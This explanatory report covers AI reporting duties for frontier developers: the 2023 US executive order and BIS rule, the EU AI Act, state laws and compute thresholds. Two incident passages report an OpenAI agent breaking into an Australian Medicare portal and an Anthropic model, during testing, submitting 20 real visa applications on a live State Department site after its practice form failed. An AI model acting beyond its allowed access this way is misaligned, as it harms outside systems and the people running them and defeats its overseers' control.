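# Reporting duties for developers of AI systems that may threaten national security or public safety

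## What reporting duties are and which ones exist

In AI policy, a reporting duty requires a company that develops AI systems to give a government information about a system, how the company tested it, or something that went wrong. It does not by itself require the company to get permission for anything. These duties apply to the few companies that build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time (each law has its own test for which models count). The duties are recent; the first US federal program of this kind began in January 2024 and lasted a year. As of December 2026, the rules in force are those of the European Union and California, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027.

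Reporting duties address the problem that developers know things before officials do. A developer knows when it is about to train a larger model, and its own staff run most of the tests and read the logs when a model misbehaves. Officials find out when the company tells them or when the damage shows. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government heard of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI has said that it did not know until August, according to the Reuters story in The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A reporting duty could have shortened only the delay between August and September,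 because a law can't make a company report what it hasn't noticed. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that the decision to notify was at their own discretion and that they would welcome a law requiring it.

### Training, weights and dual use

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model produces in response to a given input. Developers set the weights through training, in which a computer processes enormous amounts of text or other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model's output fits the data better. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model and remove the safeguards its developer added. Governments have therefore wanted to know how companies protect their weights as well as what their models can do.

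Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), initially covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running continuously at full capacity, would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10²⁶ operations. Compute is a practical trigger for reporting because a company can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can be sure what a model can do until it has been trained and tested. But the amount of compute used doesn't show how dangerous the resulting model is.

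Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a model do harmful or forbidden things, such as explaining how to produce a pathogen or breaking into a server. A red team may find nothing because the model is safe or because the team did not try very hard, so its result means little without a description of its effort.

The idea of dual use predates AI. Export controls apply it to goods with both civilian and military applications, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives sensors, lasers and avionics as examples. AI models fit this description well. For example, a model that helps a bank's engineers find flaws in its software could also help a thief find them. Biden's order used the term "dual-use foundation model" for a broadly capable model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public safety,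 or that someone could easily modify to do so.

### Four kinds of report

The simplest report is notice of a training run, in which a company tells the government that it has trained, is training or plans to train a model above a certain size. The notice can contain little about risk, since the model may not exist yet, but it gives officials time to prepare and lets them know which models to examine. Executive Order 14110 required information on "any ongoing or planned activities" related to training, including how the company protected the process against intruders.

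A periodic risk report is a company's recurring assessment of the dangers its models pose and what it is doing about them. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires one about models that a company uses internally. Companies submit these reports even when nothing in particular has happened, which makes them useful for spotting trends, but the reports rely on each company's judgment of itself.

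Test results are closer to raw evidence. The 2023 order required companies to report their red-teaming results. Until official testing guidance appeared, the order itself listed the subjects to cover: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's potential to copy or spread itself.

Companies also file incident reports after something has gone wrong, usually by a deadline. California allows 15 days and New York will allow 72 hours, according to The Paypers (2026). The definition of an incident differs from law to law, and an AI agent can cause one by doing something nobody asked for. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts a case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. Anthropic had asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government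 form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. Notice of the training run would not have alerted officials to this, and there was no release to review yet because the episode took place during testing.

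None of these reports has to be public. California and New York do also require companies to publish safety frameworks, which are documents setting out how a company assesses and limits risk, but that is a separate obligation with a different audience. A report goes to a government office, and the office may keep it to itself. When developers began reporting to the US Commerce Department in January 2024, a spokesperson would not even disclose which companies had to comply, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). Federal guidance of October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), likewise has "Notify Government" and "Share Information Publicly" as two separate practices. (The three agencies are the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency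 and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.)

Licensing is a much stronger measure than a reporting duty, because a company cannot proceed until a government grants the license. With only a reporting duty, it may file its report and release its model the same day. One agency can handle both licensing and reporting. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* describes a September 2023 proposal by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley for a new agency that would register developers, issue licenses and gather data on incidents.

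In pre-release testing, the government's own experts can examine the model and try things the company did not, instead of relying only on the company's report of its test results. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets developers voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service identifies a weakness of a voluntary scheme, which is that a major developer can decline to take part.

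### From promises to duties

Before any federal reporting duty existed, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023 to develop AI in a "safe, secure, and transparent" manner. These included testing models before release and sharing information with governments and one another about managing risks. By the end of October, 15 companies had made such commitments, according to City A.M.'s *US will force Big Tech firms to disclose AI safety strategies*.

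President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Roll Call described it as codifying the July commitments, which is partly true, but the order also covered companies that had not volunteered. It applied to any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential dual-use foundation model. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents certain powers over industry for national defense. The Commerce Department was receiving reports by late January 2024. Industry groups objected that a government review process would slow innovation. That objection is stronger against licensing than against this order, whose reporting provisions required companies to provide information but did not make them wait for approval before releasing a model.

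The mandatory phase was short, ending when Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025. A further order, printed in the Federal Register (2025) on January 31, directed officials to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under the rescinded order.

### Where the regimes stand in December 2026

The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence," or "SI," simply to mean AI, as MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) explains. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. Trump has ordered the executive branch to use the new terms in all official communications "to the maximum extent permitted by law," according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). In late November he said that the Securities and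 Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory as well, though a binding rule for listed companies would probably need a formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge. NIST's unit for this work is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In American federal documents from autumn 2026, then, an "SI company" is an ordinary AI company. The October guidance is mainly for organizations working with "highly capable SI agents," where the words "highly capable," rather than "SI," limit which systems are meant.

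The table shows the main regimes as they stood in early December 2026.

| Regime | Issuer | Type of report | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | President Biden | Training notices and test results | US Commerce Department | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | European Union | Notice of qualifying models; incident reports | European Commission's AI Office | Binding since August 2025 for general-purpose models |
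| SB 53 | California | Incident reports; periodic risk summaries | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Binding since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York | Incident reports | State AI office (DIGIT) | Enacted; binding from January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Incident reports | State authorities | Enacted; binding from the start of 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | President Trump | No required report; early access to models | Federal agencies, including the NSA | Voluntary |
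| SI Force demand (October 2026) | White House task force | Incident reports | Federal officials, through a channel still in design | Demanded; no binding rule announced |
| Announced AI law | Australian government | Incident reports | Australian government | Proposed; bill planned for 2027 |

In the United States, reporting duties are most firmly established in state law. According to The Paypers, New York has already opened a portal where large developers must register by January 1, 2027, when its law takes effect. Illinois has requirements much like California's but also requires independent audits, which Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, says will start in 2028.

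It is harder to know what developers are giving the federal government under Executive Order 14409. In August the administration told a handful of firms that it would not publish the framework for its voluntary reviews, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). The decision added to industry concern that other firms might not opt in because they knew too little about the process. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported in September that the framework had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that their models caused before release.

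The October demand is the hardest to classify. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a White House task force on AI then only days old, declared that developers must report incidents immediately and repair any harm. It called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step, according to *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, UA.News' summary of Anadolu Agency and Axios reporting. The summary mentions no penalty and no means of checking compliance. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification," but their first formal meeting, on October 15, did not take up any new laws or rules, according to Stan's (2026) *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, was assigned to design a reporting process for companies. The next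 day, NIST, NSA and CISA published their guidance, under which notifying the government is voluntary.

A month later, at a White House meeting on November 12, Michael said he was still working with companies on reporting protocols, according to a Bloomberg account relayed in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. Task force officials at the meeting urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next twelve months, so that companies would be more willing to come forward. Such an incentive suits voluntary reporting, and on this evidence a company that ignored the October demand would risk the White House's displeasure but no stated penalty.

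The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed in late September, is also voluntary. The signatories agreed on December 3 to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These are arrangements inside the companies, and none of the milestones the White House announced is a report to the government.

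Australia intends to go further. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced on November 10 that companies would have to notify the government of security incidents and allow independent evaluation of their models. A new regulator would be able to impose "significant penalties." The government was still writing the legislation that day, according to *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026).

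In June 2026, a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would require large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the NIST center. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, it would also override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, which could displace some of the duties that now bind companies in the United States. By late November, according to Tam, neither this draft nor any other congressional proposal for mandatory safety rules had become law.

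## What the 2023 US executive order asked companies to report

Section 4.2(a) of Executive Order 14110 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to begin requiring developers of potential dual-use foundation models to report "on an ongoing basis." The order specified what the reports had to cover but left the forms, dates and follow-up to the Commerce Department, so companies had nothing to submit until the department acted.

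### What Commerce had to ask about

Companies had to describe any current or planned training, including the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected its integrity against "sophisticated threats." The concern is that someone who tampers with the training data or code may be able to plant a flaw that the developer doesn't notice.

To address the separate risk of theft, the order required companies to tell the department who owned a model's weights, who possessed them and what measures protected them. The owner and the possessor can be different companies, for example when a developer stores its weights in a cloud provider's data center, and a thief could then try to break into either one.

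The order required companies to report their red-teaming results and describe what they had done to improve them. The testing was supposed to follow guidance from NIST. Until that guidance existed, a company had to report the results of any tests "that the company has conducted" on four subjects (biological weapons, software flaws, influence on real or virtual events, and self-replication). This wording didn't require companies to run any tests, so a developer that had never checked whether its model could help make a pathogen would have had nothing to report on that subject. The interim list was also narrower than the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which named chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. NIST's AI Safety Institute had published draft guidelines on misuse by July 2024, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to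 the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024).

The duty to report computing clusters covered more parties than the order's other reporting duties. It applied to any company, individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale cluster, even if they never trained a model. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Officials could then compare hardware with declared plans, and a very large cluster with no declared training run would have been a reason to ask questions.

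Section 4.2(a) did not require developers to report incidents. If a customer had used a finished model to help break into a company's network, the section would not have required the developer to tell the Department of Commerce.

### The interim rule

Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary of Commerce, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, to set and regularly update the technical conditions for which models and computing clusters had to be reported. Until those conditions were set, the reporting duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences. They applied to a cluster only if it had a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, its machines were in a single data center, and its network links ran faster than 100 gigabits per second.

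This rule covered any model above the compute threshold, and Commerce did not have to show that the model was dangerous. But in September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency in charge of the reports, wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use." The first reports therefore probably dealt more with plans, hardware and security than with finished models above the threshold.

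### Foreign customers of American clouds

A foreign developer can rent a cluster instead of building one. Section 4.2(c) told the Secretary to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The report would have to identify the customer and disclose the training run. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to give the same details to the American provider, which would pass them on to Commerce. If a reseller refused, the provider would have to stop it from selling the provider's services. Until the Secretary set other criteria, a model counted if its training required more than 10²⁶ operations and took place on a cluster of the size described above.

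Under Section 4.2(d), foreign resellers would also have to verify their foreign customers' identities and keep records of their names, addresses, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses they logged in from.

These provisions asked a company to report on its customers instead of itself, and they rested on a different legal basis, a national emergency over malicious cyber activity. Commerce had a draft rule by the end of January 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). BSA (2024), a software industry group, commented on it that April. The draft also carried out parts of Executive Order 13984, which Trump had signed on January 19, 2021.

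### The survey of January 2024

Shortly before the 90-day deadline, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at a Stanford event that the administration was preparing to use the Defense Production Act to make companies disclose their largest training projects, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). On January 26, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Developers it had not identified presumably got no survey.

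Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that companies had agreed on categories of safety tests but did not yet have to meet a common standard. Two developers could therefore both report good results on biological weapons even if one had used a much harder test. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they’re released to the public." A survey could help the government learn this only if the company had run good tests and answered honestly.

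The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs surveys like this for many industries, usually asking about employment, supply chains, finances and research. In a paperwork filing, it listed a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment" among its recent surveys, next to ones on influenza vaccine and older types of computer chip. BIS called the AI survey "mandatory" in the Federal Register notice and a "pilot survey" in its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). Both can be true if BIS was testing its questions on companies that were required to answer.

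Complaints about those questions are some of the best public evidence of what BIS asked. The Software & Information Industry Association (2024) asked BIS to keep revising the benchmarks it collected as measures of general performance, because benchmarks are imperfect and companies can game them. It wanted BIS to focus less on whether a company would "pause" development or deployment and more on whether the right safeguards were in place. It also wrote that outside evaluators usually can't decide whether a model is fit for deployment, and that the questions should reflect this. The survey apparently covered benchmark scores, tests for dangerous capabilities, pauses and the role of outside evaluators, but this is inferred from one trade group's letter.

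The government has not published the answers, and the Defense Production Act forbids it from doing so unless the president determines that keeping them secret is contrary to the national defense. The public record does not show how many companies answered, whether any reported a dangerous capability, or whether the answers changed any official decision. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the survey was useful.

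### From one survey to a quarterly duty

The order called for information on an ongoing basis, which a single survey could not provide. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have required regular reporting, and gave the public until October 11 to comment.

BIS justified the rule mostly on military supply grounds. It argued that makers of aircraft, signals equipment and cybersecurity software were already using AI and would need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive with foreign rivals. The government therefore had to know how many American companies could build such models. It also needed evidence that the models were reliable enough for work in which an accident could kill someone, and secure enough that an enemy could not disable them. BIS's last reason, that hostile states or terrorists might use the models to develop weapons, was much closer to the safety concerns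 in the order. *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024), a post on the law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts, suggested that BIS emphasized defense for a practical reason, because its power to conduct surveys comes from the Defense Production Act.

The rule applied to any "covered U.S. person," which included American citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under American law (including their foreign branches), and any individual located in the United States. Universities and research centers could be covered as well as businesses. A company organized abroad was not covered as an entity, even if it sold its models to Americans.

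A covered person had to report if it engaged in either of two "applicable activities" or planned to do so within six months. The first was a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. The second was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second. BIS had tripled the network speed in the interim rule and dropped the condition that all the machines sit in one data center, so a developer could not avoid reporting by spreading connected machines over several buildings. Models trained on biological data would get a separate survey.

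"Training" meant any process by which a model learns from data, so it included the later adjustments known as fine-tuning. CCIA (2024), a computer industry association, thought this definition was too vague and asked for a list of activities that companies would not have to report.

Companies first had to email BIS a notice, due on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. Each notice had to include applicable activities planned for the following six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company had 30 calendar days to answer all of them. If BIS found a notice or an answer incomplete, the company had 14 days to resubmit it, and BIS could keep sending it back until it was complete. The company had seven days to answer questions that only clarified an earlier answer, but for these it could ask for more time.

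The questions had to cover the order's three topics: training, weights and red-teaming. BIS added a fourth, "other information" about the safety and reliability of models or about risks to national security. The Federal Register notice attributes this topic to section 4.2(a)(i) of the order, but that provision lists only the other three. The addition would have let BIS ask about almost anything to do with a model's safety, including incidents.

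BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them "well-resourced technology companies." It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours per company if there were 15. That is a little over two weeks of full-time work for one person each quarter.

### A year under the proposed rule

Suppose the rule had taken effect and a Delaware company called Tern decided in March to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, starting in July. The notice it emailed to BIS on April 15 would have to cover everything planned up to October 15, including the July run.

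BIS sends its questions on April 22, and Tern has until May 22 to reply. Tern describes its plans and its security, but it can say little about weights or red-teaming because the model does not exist yet. On June 2, BIS tells Tern that the answers are incomplete because they leave out who will hold the finished weights. Tern resubmits by June 16. On June 20, BIS asks what one of the answers meant, and Tern explains by June 27. None of this delays the training run, which Tern could have started in May.

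In its July 15 notice, Tern reports that training has begun and that it expects to buy a new cluster in December, which is within the next six-month window. Tern then receives more questions and has another 30 days to answer them.

Training ends in late August. On September 3, Tern's red team discovers that the model can find and exploit flaws in widely used software far better than anyone had predicted. Under the proposed rule, such a discovery does not start a reporting deadline. Tern sends its next notice on October 15, BIS replies with questions on October 24, and the answers are due on November 23. BIS might first read about the discovery 81 days after it happened. The rule does not prevent Tern from releasing the model before then, and Tern does so on November 10.

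The following January 15, Tern reports that it has bought the cluster. If it has no further runs or purchases to report, it still has to send an "affirmation of no applicable activities" on each of the next seven quarterly dates, ending in October of the year after. It can then stop until it has something new to report.

It is less clear what Tern would have to do about the cluster in the meantime. The rule's text counts acquiring a cluster as an activity, but not continuing to own one, so one report seems to be enough. Under the explanation printed with the rule, however, the company would keep reporting until it had affirmed seven times that its earlier information was unchanged. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked BIS whether a company had to keep reporting the same cluster every quarter. CCIA suggested letting a company simply confirm that the cluster was still operating.

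### What commenters wanted changed

BIS said quarterly reports would give the government timely information on a schedule companies could plan around. The trade groups thought this was too frequent. SIIA and CCIA asked for reports once or twice a year, and the Chamber wanted them only once. CCIA also wanted companies to have 60 days to answer questions, and said BIS would struggle to review so much material every quarter.

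AI safety groups, by contrast, thought a quarter was too long to wait for bad news. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, recommended that companies report unforeseen dual-use capabilities within one week of discovering them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also wanted special reports on significant unexpected developments, and MIRI's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) suggested basing the regular schedule on how long large training runs usually take.

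BIS could have reconciled these requests by requiring companies to report urgent findings within a week and routine updates twice a year. It would then have learned of Tern's discovery by September 10, and companies would have filed half as many scheduled notices. The proposed rule instead required frequent routine reports and had no faster channel for urgent findings.

All three trade groups said that 333 hours per company was too low, though none offered its own figure. The Chamber gave the most concrete reason, that a report would need work from the teams that run the computers, build the models, test them, forecast customer demand and handle legal matters. (It also read 333 hours as the maximum per company. If the total is fixed at 5,000 hours, 333 is the minimum, because fewer companies would mean more hours for each.) The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements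 for the Development of Advanced AI Models* agreed with BIS that the costs were minimal compared with those of developing large models or running clusters. The trade groups may well have been right about the hours, but the small relative cost is more important. Even if BIS's estimate was ten times too low, each of 15 companies would have spent about 3,300 hours a year, less than two full-time employees work.

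SIIA worried about startups too. BIS's answer, that small companies do not have the computing power to reach the thresholds, was convincing in 2024.

The objection to email was stronger. BIS acknowledged that the reports would be "extremely sensitive," yet the rule had companies send their notices to an ordinary email address. SIIA warned that encrypting an attachment doesn't protect it from an intruder who can read the inbox if the password is sent in a second email. It proposed a secure portal like the one CISA uses for software suppliers. The trade groups also wanted an explicit exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. BIS had said only that it would treat the reports as confidential under the Defense Production Act.

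Commenters also disagreed about what a useful answer looks like. SIIA wanted room for explanations, since many safeguards belong to the product built around a model rather than to the model. Chaudhry wanted the raw data from red-teaming, including odd results that companies tend to discard, and anonymous profiles showing the testers' expertise and any financial ties to the developer. He reasoned that an average can hide the result that matters. For example, a model that gives useless advice on pathogens 99 times and excellent advice once would look safe on average. A company's explanations would reveal that problem only if the company chose to mention it, so on this point Chaudhry's request would have been more useful to officials, though it would have left BIS holding far more sensitive data.

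The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, supported collecting information but objected to using compute as the trigger for reporting and preferred measures of performance. It also argued that questions about who owns and possesses model weights make little sense for open-source projects, which may have many informal contributors in several countries. This is a real problem, because once a developer publishes its weights, anyone may possess them and there is no longer a secret to protect. BIS could have asked developers of open models different questions, which is roughly what the think tank requested.

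The rule's main weakness was that it relied on companies to come forward. BIS would send its questions only after a company had emailed a notice, and the rule included no way to find companies that did not send one. Chaudhry proposed a confidential channel for employees and a registry of large collections of advanced chips, backed by reports from chipmakers and data centers, so that officials could check notices against hardware. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from IAPS, another think tank, asked for a voluntary way for employees and third parties to report.

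### The revocation of January 20, 2025

BIS never issued a final rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, five days after the most recent proposed quarterly reporting date had passed without any company having to send a notice.

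The rescission ended the instruction to require reports, but not the power to require them. BIS had also relied on the Defense Production Act and Executive Order 13603, a 2012 order that delegated the president's survey powers to the Commerce Department, and neither depended on Biden's order. A later administration could in principle survey AI developers again under the same authority, subject to the legal objections discussed in a later section. There has been no public statement on whether Commerce still holds the answers from 2024 or has used them.

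## How laws decide which developers must report

BIS took its reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations from Biden's order. Both the order and the proposed rule are now defunct, but California, New York and Illinois all wrote the same number into their laws. The European Union's threshold is a tenth of that, so a company may have to notify the European Commission about a model that no American law covers.

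California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, use the same definition of a frontier model. Each law defines a "large" frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only the large ones must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

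New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. It exempts accredited New York colleges and universities doing academic research, but the BIS proposal could have covered them. Despite such differences, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, because frontier developers will offer their models in all three states.

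The EU has two thresholds for the compute used to train a model. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025), the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission. The lower threshold comes from the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, which count a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will enforce the Act based on the interpretation they set out, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. An earlier draft had suggested 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

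| Regime | Compute trigger | Does fine-tuning count? | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order (revoked) | Over 10²⁶; over 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Not stated | Clusters: 10²⁰ operations per second, one data center, links over 100 gigabits per second |
| BIS proposal, 2024 (never final) | Training run over 10²⁶ | Yes | Clusters: over 10²⁰ operations per second, links over 300 gigabits per second |
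| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ for presumed systemic risk | Yes | Commission can designate other models |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Yes | Revenue over $500 million for added duties |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Yes | Same revenue test; link to New York |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ | Yes | Same revenue test |

### Estimating training compute

The guidelines from the European Commission (2025) include an annex on two ways to estimate compute, one based on the model's architecture and the other on the hardware that trained it. The architecture method needs only two facts about the model:

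training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, mostly its weights. Tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. To process one token, the computer multiplies each weight by another number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more per weight, for a total of about six. Under the BIS proposal in the Federal Register, companies were to count a combined multiplication and addition as two operations. Counting it as one would have halved a company's operation count.

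The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is almost four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and less than two-fifths of the American threshold. The EU's lower threshold is 10²³ operations, which Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner relates to a model with one billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. By the same formula, such a model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach that threshold.

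The formula can greatly overestimate training computation if it counts every parameter of a model that uses only some of them at a time. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. Counting all of them would give 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly put the model well above the threshold.

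The hardware method works from the machines instead:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of peak speed that chips achieve, which is below 100% because they spend some time waiting for data. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilization, 20,000 H100s perform about 7.9 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and take about 146 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. They would take 195 days at 30% utilization and 117 days at 50%.

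That cluster would have been far too small to report under BIS's hardware test, though the company would still have had to report the training run. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s at the same peak speed, five times the capacity needed to train a reportable model in five months. BIS excluded the doubling in advertised speed that these chips get from "sparsity," a technique for skipping some of the arithmetic, but it didn't specify a number format. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so about 51,000 would have been enough to meet the test.

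Officials can use one method to check the other. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours. To perform 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, the chips would have had to run at about a third of their 16-bit peak, which is plausible. If a company's figures implied that its chips had run at only 5% of their peak, officials would have reason to ask what else the company had used the chips for.

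### What counts as training

After the main training run, developers usually fine-tune the model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The state laws add the operations used in this work to those used in the original run. If a company spends 9 × 10²⁵ operations on the main run and 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the company has trained a frontier model. The laws count "any subsequent" work of this kind, so a model can cross the threshold after its release, and a developer near the threshold has to keep a running total.

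The 2023 order, as printed in the Federal Register, set its threshold for the model as a whole and did not mention fine-tuning. BIS counted fine-tuning as training, but its threshold was a "training run" of more than 10²⁶ operations, and it did not say whether to add up separate runs on the same model. The company in this example might not have had to report to BIS.

The EU's count is broader because Recital 111 of the AI Act includes computation used to generate synthetic data, which is training material that another model has written. The state laws don't mention this computation. The difference matters more as developers rely on large models to write training material for new ones.

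A company that modifies another company's model may not be a frontier developer itself. The California and New York laws define a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. A startup that downloads a very large open model and fine-tunes it a little has not used that much computing power itself, so it should not qualify. The Illinois definition is shorter and less explicit on this point, but it probably leads to the same result. Companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

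The EU instead treats a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A company that exceeds the threshold with a systemic-risk model takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

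A third of Llama 3.1's compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, so under this rule a company could use 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to modify the model without meeting the test, even though a new model trained with that much compute would exceed the systemic-risk threshold. However, the test is only indicative, and Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission will assess case by case whether a change is significant.

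### The lower threshold for biology

The 2023 order's limit for biological models was a thousand times lower than its general limit, and some models had already passed it by the time BIS proposed its rule. In June 2024, the American company EvolutionaryScale announced a protein model called ESM3. Its largest version has 98 billion parameters, and its training data contained about 771 billion unique tokens. Using that token count, the formula gives 4.5 × 10²³ operations, over four times the limit. The developers reported 1.07 × 10²⁴, more than ten times the limit. The formula's result is lower because it should count every token the model processed, including repeats. The reported total implies that the model processed about 1.8 trillion tokens.

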